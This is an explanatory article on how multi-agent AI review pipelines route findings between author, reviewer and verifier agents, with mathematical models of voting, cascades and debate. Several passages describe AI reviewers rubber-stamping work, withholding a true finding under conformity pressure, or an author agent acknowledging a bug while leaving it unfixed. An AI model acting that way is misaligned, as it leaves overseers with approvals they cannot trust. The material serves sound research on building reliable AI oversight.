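# Feedback routing in multi-agent review pipelines

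## What feedback routing is and the choices it involves

In a group of AI agents working on one task, feedback routing is the set of rules that determines which agent receives which output, when, and in what form. It applies wherever some agents produce work and others check it before it is accepted. The most common case is software, where one agent writes a change to a program and others read it and report faults. The rules determine which reports go back to the writer and whether the change can go ahead without a response to them. Much of the remaining research uses mathematical problems, where an answer key can show which agent was right.

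An agent in this sense is a large language model with software around it. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the surrounding software "scaffolding": the tools the model can call, its memory, and the protocols through which it exchanges messages. An agent typically plans a step, takes it (running a test, say), reads the result, and repeats. Everything the model takes into account at a given step has to fit in its context window, the text it reads before producing more. Two copies of the same model can reach different verdicts on the same code because their context windows contain different text, and routing largely determines what that text is.

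In a review pipeline, some agents produce work and others check it before it is accepted. The author agent (also called the solver, executor or generator) writes and revises the work, and a reviewer reads it and reports problems, called findings. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the feedback-routing rule as one part of a larger protocol, which also covers the agents' roles, the rules for revising and submitting an answer, and the topology, meaning the graph of who can send messages to whom. Real pipelines tend to differ in several of these at once, so comparing two of them seldom isolates the effect of routing.

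### One change, from author agent to merge

Suppose an online shop's payment code gives up whenever the card processor is slow to reply, and someone files a request for it to try again before showing the customer an error. An author agent picks up the request, reads the project's files, and edits the payment function to send the charge a second time after ten seconds without a reply. It runs the existing tests, which pass. But the edit will charge the customer twice if the processor took the first payment and only its reply was lost.

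The author agent opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge changes from one branch of the code into another, with the discussion, test results and changed lines (the "diff") in one place. The pipeline sends the diff to the reviewers, perhaps with the original request and some surrounding files. The reviewers return findings, which another agent may combine or test. The remaining findings go to the author agent, which edits the code and submits a new version. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) divides this work into two tasks, writing review comments and refining the code, and a pipeline can do well at one and badly at the other.

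The new version may go through another round of review. Once the required checks and approvals are in place, a person or an automatic rule merges the change and the shop's customers start using it. An approval applies to a particular version, so if the author agent edits the code after a reviewer has approved it, the change will contain lines that nobody reviewed. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes an optional setting that dismisses the approval as soon as someone pushes new code.

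### The choices

A designer has to decide how much of the author agent's reasoning the reviewer sees. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) defines a strict form of fresh-context review, in which a new session receives only the finished work and a standard review prompt, without the conversation, intermediate reasoning or instructions that led to the work. By contrast, *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which each reviewer gets the problem, the author's reasoning steps and the answer. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) concerns reviewers that also receive the author agent's trajectory, the record of the steps it took.

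A fresh context is meant to prevent anchoring, since a model that still has its own justification in the context window tends to defend the work. But the reasoning can hold evidence missing from the diff. A line in the payment agent's log such as "assuming the processor rejects duplicate charges" would lead a reviewer straight to the bug, though it might also lead a reviewer to accept the assumption and move on. Designers sometimes remove the user's request along with the reasoning, but these are separate decisions, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out about one comparison that changed both. Without the request, a reviewer can spot a crash but has little way of telling whether the code does what the user wanted. The same model in a new session also has the same training, and therefore the same blind spots.

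Another choice is whether, and when, reviewers see one another's findings. In blind review, each reviewer reports before seeing anyone else's report. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes two alternatives for agents answering a question. In "debate", all agents answer independently, then each sees every other agent's first answer and may revise its own. In a "chain", agents answer in turn, and each sees all the earlier answers. A developer writing on LWN, a news site about Linux, described a mixed approach in which an analysis runs three times, twice blind and once with the earlier findings supplied. The timing matters because findings read before a review can steer where the reviewer looks, while findings read after the report is filed can only add to it.

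A pipeline can send every finding directly to the author agent as written, including duplicates and contradictions. Wang and colleagues argue that sorting through these would distract the author from revising, so they add a meta-reviewer. This is one kind of aggregator, an agent or rule that merges several reviewers' findings. An aggregator can keep the union of all findings, take a vote on them, or write a summary. A verifier checks whether the fault reported in a finding is real, by rereading the code or running it. In the pipeline that Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes, the verifier cannot file its own findings and only tries to disprove those it receives. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, use a critic that examines the review itself. In the stricter version of their protocol, the critic accepts the review, cites code that contradicts a finding,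 or objects without such evidence. If the critic objects without evidence, the reviewer must answer by citing code.

Any such intermediary can also lose a true finding. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that a coordinating agent becomes a bottleneck and that critical details are often lost after several handoffs.

Designers must also choose which agents receive a finding. The author agent is the obvious recipient, but a separate agent could make the fixes, and other reviewers may need to know about the finding. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a security reviewer discovers an authentication flaw that changes what the architecture reviewer should conclude. Some systems use a message bus, in which agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers the matching messages. If the router misclassifies a finding,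 no agent receives it, but the system keeps running. Pipelines also differ in where they place the finding in the recipient's input. Yang and colleagues contrast two pipelines, one of which delivers criticism in a separate advice field that the author agent can acknowledge without changing its answer. The other writes the criticism into the author agent's working context.

A finding may be advice, or it may operate a gate, a point at which an agent, a test or a person can stop the work. The on-screen wording doesn't reliably show which. On GitHub, a reviewer who selects "Request changes" blocks the change only if the project has a rule that requires reviews, in which case the change waits until that same reviewer approves it. Approvals from GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, do not count toward the required number. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a person who assigned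 Copilot to an issue cannot approve the pull request that Copilot then raises. Anthropic's AI reviewer also treats findings as advice. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, the review always ends in a neutral status, and a team that wants to block merges has to write its own rule based on the severity counts. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead for making agent sign-off the gate for most changes and keeping human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code.

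A gate needs a rule for what to do when a review doesn't arrive. If a reviewer times out, a gate that opens by default lets unchecked work through, while one that stays closed holds up good work until someone notices.

The last choice is who or what ends the loop. It can be the reviewer, the aggregator, a vote of the whole group, or a counter that stops after a fixed number of rounds. Most designs combine a judgement with a limit. Qiu and Gill accept the work if the reviewer and critic immediately agree that it has no flaws, and otherwise allow them up to five exchanges before the author agent edits. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) gives the decision to a supervisor, which merges two reviewers' comments and removes unsupported ones, and allows at most three rounds of revision. The designer must also decide what happens to work that reaches the limit without approval. Anthropic's guide suggests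 passing it to a person, or returning the best attempt with its known problems stated.

### Common designs

The simplest arrangement is an author and one reviewer in a loop, which Anthropic's guide calls generator-verifier:

1. The author agent produces a draft.
2. The reviewer checks it against stated criteria, then accepts it or returns findings.
3. The author agent revises the draft and resubmits it.
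4. The loop stops at acceptance or at the round limit.

A chain of reviewers adds readers one after another:

1. Reviewer A reads the draft and writes a report.
2. Reviewer B reads the draft and A's report, and adds to it.
3. Reviewer C reads the draft and both earlier reports.
4. The author agent receives the accumulated report. In some versions it revises between reviewers, so that each one reads a different draft.

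Parallel blind reviewers with an aggregator work at the same time and apart. In MARS the steps run as follows:

1. Every reviewer receives the same draft.
2. Each returns a decision to accept or reject, a confidence score and its reasons.
3. The meta-reviewer reads all the reports, resolves conflicts and issues one decision.
4. After a rejection, the author agent gets a single set of suggestions, and its revised draft goes back to the reviewers.

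Where false alarms are the main worry, designers often separate finders from verifiers:

1. Several finders search the change, often with a different class of fault assigned to each.
2. A verifier tries to confirm or disprove each candidate finding.
3. A program or another agent merges duplicates, before or after that check.
4. Confirmed findings go to the author agent.

Broadcast removes the private channels. Every agent sees every message and the same current draft. Yang and colleagues run it with three peers:

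1. The peers discuss the problem, and a poll of their confidence picks one speaker at a time.
2. A candidate answer becomes the shared draft.
3. Each peer approves, rejects or revises it.
4. A revision replaces the shared draft, and the peers vote again.
5. The group submits the answer when all three approve.

A shared database has no fixed order of turns:

1. A setup step writes the task into the store.
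2. Agents read whatever is relevant to them, act on it, and write their findings back.
3. Other agents pick up those findings in their own time.
4. Work stops when the time budget runs out, when several cycles bring no new findings, or when a designated agent rules that the store holds enough.

Agents can read a finding in a shared store without having to answer it, whereas broadcast, as Yang and colleagues run it, requires every peer to vote on the draft. The designs can also be combined. Cloudflare uses a finder-and-verifier pipeline in which all stages write to one database, so that a crash does not lose earlier work. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts topologies into four classes: layered, centralized, decentralized and shared message pool. These correspond roughly to chains, aggregators, broadcast and shared databases, respectively.

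### Echo effects and rubber-stamping

Communication among reviewers can spread a correction or an error. An echo effect occurs when agents repeat and strengthen an error because they read it from one another. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, use "echo chamber" for the case in which a message reinforces an error that several agents already share, and they give a way to measure it. They run the receiving agent once with the message and once with the message deleted or scrambled, holding everything else fixed, and record how strongly the agent favours each answer. Let w be the shared wrong answer and c the correct one. Let F₁ be the score (a log probability) that the agent gives an answer with the message present, and F₀ the score without it. The effect of the message is then

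Δ = [F₁(w) − F₀(w)] − [F₁(c) − F₀(c)]

and a positive Δ means that the message moved the agent toward the shared error.

The rerun matters because correlated errors, mistakes that fall on the same cases, are another common source of agreement on a wrong answer. Reviewers can make them without communicating. Reid and colleagues distinguish conformity bias, which arises while agents interact, from monoculture collapse, which comes from building the agents on the same or similar models. Blind review stops an error from spreading between reviewers, but it doesn't remove blind spots they all had from the start, which reduce the value of each extra reviewer.

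Rubber-stamping is approving work without a check that could have led to rejection. Approving code unread is rubber-stamping even if the code is sound, but missing a subtle bug in a careful review is not. One cause, according to Anthropic's guide, is an instruction without criteria. A verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. Liu and colleagues describe a case with a different cause, in which a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers and the testing agent instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers. The next review accepted those tests as correct, although the request had been in the shared message pool throughout.

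Software faults can produce the same result with no judgement involved. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a review cancelled at the wrong moment could still be recorded as complete. For a review to be trustworthy, the paper therefore requires evidence that the reviewer received the complete material, returned a usable response, and ran on a separate provider and pool of resources from the author.

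### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose a set of changes contains ten real bugs. The reviewers file eight findings, and six of them each describe a different real bug. Precision, the share of findings that are correct, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of real bugs found, is 6/10, or 60%. Many papers combine the two into a single figure, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.67 here.

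Neither number depends on what the author agent does next. Suppose it changes the code in response to three of the six correct findings. Uptake, the share of correct findings that change the next version, is then 50%. One of the three edits doesn't fix its bug, so two bugs are gone and eight remain. The quality of the final work depends on those eight and on any new bug the author agent introduced while responding to a false finding. Yang and colleagues measure detection, uptake and repair separately because a system can do well at one stage and lose the benefit at the next.

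Published figures sometimes blend these quantities. Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, defines an AI code reviewer's "resolution rate" as the share of reported bugs that the author has fixed by the time of the merge. In the example above that is two out of eight, or 25%, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the reviewer was often wrong or the author often ignored it. Recall is hard to measure because it requires a list of every real bug. A benchmark can supply one by planting bugs or by counting what human reviewers commented on. No such list exists for a live codebase, so Cloudflare declines to state a miss rate for its own system.

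### One bug and three reviewers

In the earlier payment change example, reviewer A finds nothing wrong. Reviewer B falsely reports that the ten-second wait will freeze the page for other customers. Reviewer C notices that a lost reply leads to a double charge. From here on, only the routing changes, while the code and the reviewers' abilities stay the same.

Under a blind majority vote, the three reviewers report separately and the aggregator keeps a finding if at least two of them made it. The double charge has only one vote, so the aggregator drops it, the author agent never receives it, and the bug goes into the shop. The same rule also removes B's false alarm, which is why designers use votes. The threshold need not be a majority. Kaplan describes an early version of Bugbot that made eight passes over a change and discarded only the bugs that turned up in a single pass. That rule would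 still have discarded the double charge. Voting also requires the aggregator to match findings that describe the same bug. If two reviewers describe one bug in different words and the aggregator files them as two bugs, each gets only one vote.

If the pipeline takes the union of findings and uses a verifier, both reports go to the verifier. The verifier takes B's claim, traces how the server handles waiting requests, and rejects it. For C's claim, it writes a test in which a simulated processor accepts the charge and then loses its reply. The test records two charges, so the pipeline sends the finding to the author agent with the failing test attached. If the verifier has no simulated processor and can't confirm the fault, the outcome depends on how the pipeline handles unconfirmed findings. Cloudflare's pipeline treats a finding without a working demonstration as false, so it would discard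 the double-charge finding.

If the reviewers instead work in a visible chain, with A first, A approves and writes that the retry logic is correct and all tests pass. C then has that statement in its context window when it reads the code. C may still report the double charge, soften the finding into a passing remark, or leave it out and approve. Reid and colleagues expect the pressure to conform to grow with the number of agents that already agree and with their apparent confidence, and a prompt that asks the reviewers to reach consensus can add to it. If C withholds the finding, a person who later opens the pull request will see an approval that looks the same as one from an independent check. The order also matters, because if C went first, A and B would read about the double charge before forming a view, and either could confirm it.

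The author agent still has to act on a finding after receiving it. The agent might reply that it has noted the risk but leave the code unchanged, and if the finding is only advice, the change can merge without a fix. The proper fix is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the processor recognises the second attempt as a repeat. That edit produces a new version of the code, which none of the three reviewers has seen.

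## What mathematical models predict

In the payment example, changing the routing changed the outcome even though the code and the reviewers stayed the same. Mathematical models extend that comparison from one bug to long-run results. They simplify heavily, leaving out the code itself and representing each reviewer as either a fixed probability of being right or a number that is updated based on other reviewers' numbers. They are useful for showing which quantity a routing choice affects and how large the effect could be. A standard example is a reviewer that is right 70% of the time about whether a change is faulty.

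### Blind votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns voters who choose between two options. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: all voters are equally accurate, they are right more often than wrong, each picks exactly one option, and no voter influences another. If each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

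where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. For three voters this comes to 3p² − 2p³, or 78.4% at p = 0.7. Nine voters reach 90.1%, and the figure keeps climbing toward certainty as more join. This is the basic case for blind review followed by a vote.

When each reviewer is right less than half the time, the theorem predicts that a majority vote will be less accurate than a single reviewer. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle bug such as the double charge. At least two of them will notice it only 10.4% of the time. Keeping every issue that any reviewer finds would catch the bug 48.8% of the time, but it would also keep every false alarm.

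*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a working system that uses one language model in three set-ups to classify speakers at council meetings. Requiring two set-ups to agree gave the best precision, 93.0%, and accepting a label from either of two gave the best recall, 85.4%. The three set-ups were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper attributes this improvement to weak correlation between the set-ups. But three independent voters with those accuracies would have reached 94.3%, a gain of 7.6 points over the best set-up instead of one.

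The usual way to express that loss is as an effective number of voters. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The share of n reviewers who are right then has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of m independent reviewers has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding reviewers can't raise m above 1/r, which is 2 here. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965) and notes that it assumes roughly equal correlation between all pairs. Kohli finds that nine language-model judges count as about two independent ones.

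The effective number of reviewers does not by itself determine how accurate their majority vote is. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading calls by three language models, points out that pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often a majority of three is right. It therefore also assumes that cases vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution and that voters err independently once the difficulty is fixed. Under these assumptions, with individual accuracy p = 0.7 and pairwise correlation r = 0.5, a majority of three is right 71.4% of the time and a majority of five 71.9%. An unlimited number of voters would reach only 72.8%, less than three percentage points better than one reviewer.

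Routing affects r as well as n. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, observes that workers can inherit the same source, premise or search result, so a large vote margin can reflect a single mistake. Reviewers who never see one another's findings can still read the same misleading summary of the change.

An aggregator can also use the size of the majority's lead. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if voters are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). At p = 0.7, the majority is right 84.5% of the time whether the split is 8–6 or 2–0. A designer might therefore send close votes for a further check. That works if reviewers err independently, but a shared mistake tends to produce a lopsided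 vote, which such a rule would let through.

### Verdicts read in turn

The same reviewers could instead report one after another, each reading the earlier verdicts first. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled what happens if everyone in such a sequence reasons perfectly. Applied to code review, their model assumes that a change is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that each reviewer forms a private impression that is right with probability p, independently of the others. Reviewers cannot see the impressions behind earlier verdicts, and each gives the verdict it finds more probable.

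Take p = 0.7, and suppose that a reviewer goes with its own impression when the evidence ties.

1. The first reviewer reports its impression.
2. The second also reports its impression, since an opposing first verdict only produces a tie.
3. If the first two agree, the third follows them whatever its own impression, because two impressions outweigh one. Its verdict gives the fourth reviewer no new information, so the fourth follows as well, and so does everyone after it.
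4. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh.

This chain of reviews is an information cascade. The first two verdicts are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09 and split with probability 0.42. A split restarts the process, so the chain eventually settles on the wrong verdict with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. The margin formula for a lead of two votes gives the same result, because later verdicts add no information once one side leads by two.

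| Reviewers | Blind majority is wrong | Last verdict in a visible chain is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 15.5% |

Blind and sequential voting don't differ with three reviewers, because the third verdict in the sequence is the majority of three impressions. A difference first appears with five. The model therefore doesn't support blind voting for a team of two or three reviewers, which would have to argue instead that real reviewers defer more readily than ideal ones.

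The result also depends on the rule for ties. In the 1992 paper, a reviewer facing a tie flips a coin, and the probability of ending up in the correct cascade is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). At p = 0.7, the chance of ending up in the wrong one is 24.7%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, shows that if the second member is slightly overconfident and always follows its own signal in a tie, everyone from the third onward makes better decisions on average. Instructing a reviewing agent to report its own impression when in doubt would have a similar effect.

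The order of reviewers also affects accuracy. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second does best to defer to the first, and so does every later reviewer. The whole chain then errs 29% of the time, compared with 30% for a single ordinary reviewer. The 2021 review mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority. The equivalent in a review chain is to put the strongest model last.

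If each reviewer could see its predecessors' private impressions instead of only their verdicts, evidence would keep accumulating, and late reviewers would almost surely be right. The 1992 paper contrasts these two cases, which correspond to a real choice about what to route between reviewers. A message that contains only "approved" transmits a verdict, whereas one with a failing test or a quoted line of code transmits some of the evidence. Reviewing agents usually give reasons, so actual chains fall somewhere between the two cases.

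Cascades are also fragile. After two approvals, everyone knows that the lead rests on two impressions, so one public piece of contrary evidence of the same quality is enough for the next reviewer to start using its own judgement again. *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior* (Wolitzky, 2022), a lecture, describes two ways to supply such evidence. One is an expert whose information can outweigh any crowd, provided the others recognise the expertise and don't dismiss the dissent as an error. A test that reproduces the bug comes close to being such an expert. The other is to let some members, say every hundredth, see only their own signal. If everyone knows which members those are, the rest can eventually learn the truth from their verdicts. A long review chain could do the same by occasionally hiding earlier verdicts from a reviewer and labelling its report as blind.

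Both remedies assume a choice between two verdicts, but a review often has to locate a fault among many possible causes. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) models the right answer as a point anywhere on a line. As the 2021 review explains, some members of the group receive a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they don't know which. Because only an exact match is rewarded, copying a predecessor's exact choice is better than choosing something close to it, and a group can settle on one specific wrong answer. The equivalent in a pipeline would be several agents adopting the same mistaken root cause, down to the file and line number.

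### Repeated averaging

Agents in a cascade each speak once. In a discussion they go back and forth, and the standard simple model of that is DeGroot's (1974), from *Reaching a Consensus*. Each agent holds a number, such as its estimated probability that a change is safe. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers it reads, its own included:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

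The weight wᵢⱼ is how much agent i counts agent j's opinion when updating its own, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through others, and each gives its own opinion some weight, the agents' opinions converge to a weighted average of their initial opinions. Each agent's weight in that average measures its influence.

Suppose one lead reviewer exchanges messages with four others, who don't read one another's messages, and each agent gives equal weight to its own view and every view it reads. An agent's influence is then proportional to the number of agents it reads, counting itself, which is five for the lead and two for each of the others. The lead therefore has 5/13 of the influence, or 38%, against 15% for each colleague. If the lead starts at 90% confidence that the change is safe and the others start at 20%, the group settles at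 47%. Under full broadcast, where every agent reads every other and weighs all views equally, the group would settle at the plain average of 34%.

Adding reviewers around the lead doesn't dilute its influence much; with a thousand colleagues, it still has a third of the total. If all the initial opinions are independent and equally noisy, the final estimate of that group is only about as precise as a plain average of nine opinions. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved more generally that as such a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. The relevant routing choice is how many agents read the same agent's output. A coordinator whose summary goes back to every reviewer before the next round is in the lead's position, even if its prompt describes it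 as neutral.

Unlike perfect reasoners, agents that average opinions treat a repeated opinion as new information, so they count a view several times as it travels round the group. Full broadcast spreads influence evenly, but it can cause a different problem when agents also choose what to investigate. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated researchers choosing between two methods of uncertain quality. Each researcher tries the method that currently seems better and shares the results with their neighbours. If everyone sees all the results, early bad luck can turn the whole group against the better method, and nobody tests it again. In a ring, where each researcher hears from only two neighbours, some keep testing it for longer, and the group is slower but more often right.

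*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the advantage of sparse communication networks appears mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that groups are small, each round yields little data and the methods are nearly equal in quality. The advantage also depends on agents gathering new evidence, so it applies to a team of agents pursuing rival explanations of a crash, but hardly at all to reviewers who each read one fixed diff and vote.

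*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) shows that an averaging group can become unstable when one member checks claims against evidence and pulls the others toward the truth, but its corrections arrive late. The paper reduces the problem to equations in which each correction responds to an old error. In a simplified version, the next error equals the current error minus k times the error one round ago. If k = 1 and the current and previous errors are both 10, the errors run 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and repeat forever. Without the delay, the first correction would eliminate the error. With k = 0.25, the error shrinks toward zero despite the delay. In a review pipeline, a finding about an old draft can push the author agent to correct something it has already fixed, and stronger corrections make the overshoot worse.

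### Filtering findings

In a finder-and-verifier design, the question is how much a second check improves the list of findings. Suppose the finders report 100 problems, of which 40 are real. A verifier passes a real finding with probability t = 0.9 and a false one with probability f = 0.2. It keeps 36 real findings and 12 false ones, so precision rises from 40% to 36/48, or 75%, and the pipeline loses four real bugs. In terms of odds,

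(real : false after the check) = (real : false before) × t/f

Here the verifier multiplies the starting ratio of real to false findings, 40:60, by 4.5, which gives 3:1, or 75% precision. The starting ratio matters as much as the verifier. If only 5 findings in 100 were real, the same verifier would raise precision to 19%. If 80 were real, it would raise precision from 80% to 95% but discard eight real bugs.

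Several verifiers can vote, and here Condorcet's formula works on both error rates at once.

| Rule for keeping a finding | Real findings kept (of 40) | False findings kept (of 60) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 36.0 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Majority of three, independent | 38.9 | 6.2 | 86% |
| Majority of three, correlation 0.5 | 36.5 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Majority of three, identical | 36.0 | 12.0 | 75% |
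| All three, independent | 29.2 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Any one of three, independent | 40.0 | 29.3 | 58% |

The row for a correlation of 0.5 uses the varying-difficulty assumption from *Unanimously Bullish*. Three independent verifiers keep more real bugs and fewer false alarms than one. At a correlation of 0.5, most of that benefit disappears, although the team still runs three checks. Three copies that always return the same answer do no better than one.

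Correlation between the author agent and its verifier does similar damage. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers a gate at which work goes ahead only if a verifier approves it. The author errs with probability p, the verifier misses errors with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between the two events. A bad change gets through with probability

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

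If the author agent makes an error with probability p = 0.1 and the verifier misses it with probability q = 0.1, an undetected error occurs 1% of the time when their failures are uncorrelated. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the rate rises to 5.5%. It would be 10% with no verifier, so the correlation removes half of the verifier's protection. Giving the verifier a fresh context addresses the correlation that comes from reading the author agent's reasoning. For the correlation that comes from shared training, Banu points to verifiers that work differently, such as symbolic checks and tools.

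No rule in the table adds a bug that the finders missed, so verification can improve a report's precision but can only maintain or lower its recall. A pipeline that needs more recall has to change its finders.

### Debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a model in which debate does no more than select among the agents' first answers, although it is supposed to do more because agents can persuade one another. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent it heard give that answer, including itself.

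Take five identical agents that all hear one another, each starting with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 0.7. If all five answer correctly in the first round, the belief rises to 12/15, or 0.8. If only two do, it falls to 9/15, or 0.6. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (7 + 3.5)/15 = 0.7, exactly where it started. In general,

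E[belief after the round] = belief before the round

A process with this property is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A particular debate may go well or badly, but another round does not help on average.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears. Choi and colleagues show that this holds for identical agents that all hear one another, and for agents that hear no others. An author-reviewer pair may well break the condition. If an author agent with weights of 5 and 5 hears one reviewer whose belief is 0.9, the author's expected belief rises from 0.50 to (5 + 0.5 + 0.9)/12, or 0.53, where the 0.5 comes from counting its own answer. Even within this model, one-way routing can therefore help when it runs from a better-informed agent to a worse-informed one, though it hurts in the reverse direction.

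Neutral debate can still make a later vote less accurate. In the five-agent example, a vote is right 83.7% of the time before any discussion and 82.6% after one round. Accuracy falls because the agents have all updated on the same random sample of answers, so they are wrong together more often. If they hold their first beliefs loosely, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 7 and 3, accuracy after one round drops to 78.0%. This is a reason to record votes before opening a discussion.

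Choi and colleagues checked the model on seven benchmarks and report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. The results on one set of arithmetic questions fit less well. Five agents built on a small Qwen model voted correctly 99% of the time before debating and 67% after five rounds, while a single agent scored 81%. The mathematical model doesn't predict so large a drop, so debate itself probably reduced accuracy on those questions. The researchers also tested an idealised rule under which any agent that reaches the right answer keeps it, which raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. A real pipeline would need an answer key to apply this rule, but a ground-truth check such as a test suite can partly substitute for one.

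What the model leaves out is the content of a message. An agent in it counts answers, so "I think this is wrong" and a reproducible double charge both add 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for what an agent works out for itself from the arguments it reads. Suppose an agent with weights of 7 and 3 hears five answers and also distributes 2 units of weight according to its own critique. If the critique were no better than its current belief, 1.4 of those units would go to the right answer. If 1.8 do, the critique has an advantage of δ = 0.4, and the expected belief rises by

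δ / (old total weight + weight added this round) = 0.4/17

or from 0.70 to about 0.72. A negative δ, from an agent that persuasive errors tend to fool, lowers it. The denominator grows every round, so a steady advantage brings smaller and smaller gains, while the agents' contexts grow more alike and the final vote loses independence. In the authors' account, this is why debate often helps for a round or two and then stalls or declines.

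*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) produces an upward drift in a different way, by giving more weight to confident answers. This works if confident answers are more likely to be correct, but does harm if the most confident agent is the most mistaken.

Researchers disagree about how far the neutral result extends to open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the result depends on a finite list of answers and on updating by counts, and that creative tasks have neither. Choi and colleagues had already argued that free-form answers can be grouped by meaning and counted in the same way. Both arguments have merit for code review. Twenty differently worded approvals are in effect one answer given twenty times. But a comment that names an unhandled case may introduce an option that no other agent had considered, and a model with a fixed list of answers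 cannot represent that.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a more general condition for a useful message in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* A judge gains from a debate only if the messages carry information about the truth that the judge doesn't already have. Suppose a judge puts the chance that a bug is real at 70%, or odds of 7:3. A test result that is three times as likely if the bug is real moves the odds to 7:1, or 87.5%. A message that any debater would have sent whether or not the bug was real leaves the odds at 7:3. Debaters rewarded for winning may send only messages of this second kind, so competition doesn't guarantee that the judge will improve. Debaters told to agree leave out disagreements that could have changed the judge's mind.

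*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that if agents hold different private information, neither combining their predictions nor having them debate can be more informative than having all of that information in one place. So if the evidence fits in one context window, sending the logs, tests and code to a single capable reviewer is in principle at least as good as having several agents each review a part and exchange conclusions. However, the proof assumes ideal reasoners, and a real model may overlook things in a long input.

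### Unchecked workers and a checking hub

In all of these models, the agents work on the same question. Large tasks are often split so that each agent writes a different part, and adding agents then adds places where an error can enter. Banu gives a bound for this case, assuming that n workers each independently make an error with probability p and that the combined result fails if even one error survives. Without a check, it fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing this by p gives the amplification factor, which is how many times as likely the group is to fail as one worker on one part. This factor is at most n. If all the work passes through a hub that catches each error with probability d, the failure probability becomes 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, and the factor is at most n(1 − d).

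In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a deployment change, and each has a 10% chance of making an error (p = 0.1). Without checking, the change fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A hub that catches half of the errors reduces the failure rate to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43. The model assumes that the hub introduces no errors and is equally good at catching every worker's mistakes. Banu cautions against reading measured amplification factors as estimates of n or d, because those factors are defined differently.

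Correlated errors have a different effect here than in a vote. If the workers tend to fail on the same occasions, their errors are concentrated in fewer of the combined results, so more of those results are error-free. Correlation between the workers and the hub is harmful, however, because a hub that tends to miss the errors the workers make has a low d.

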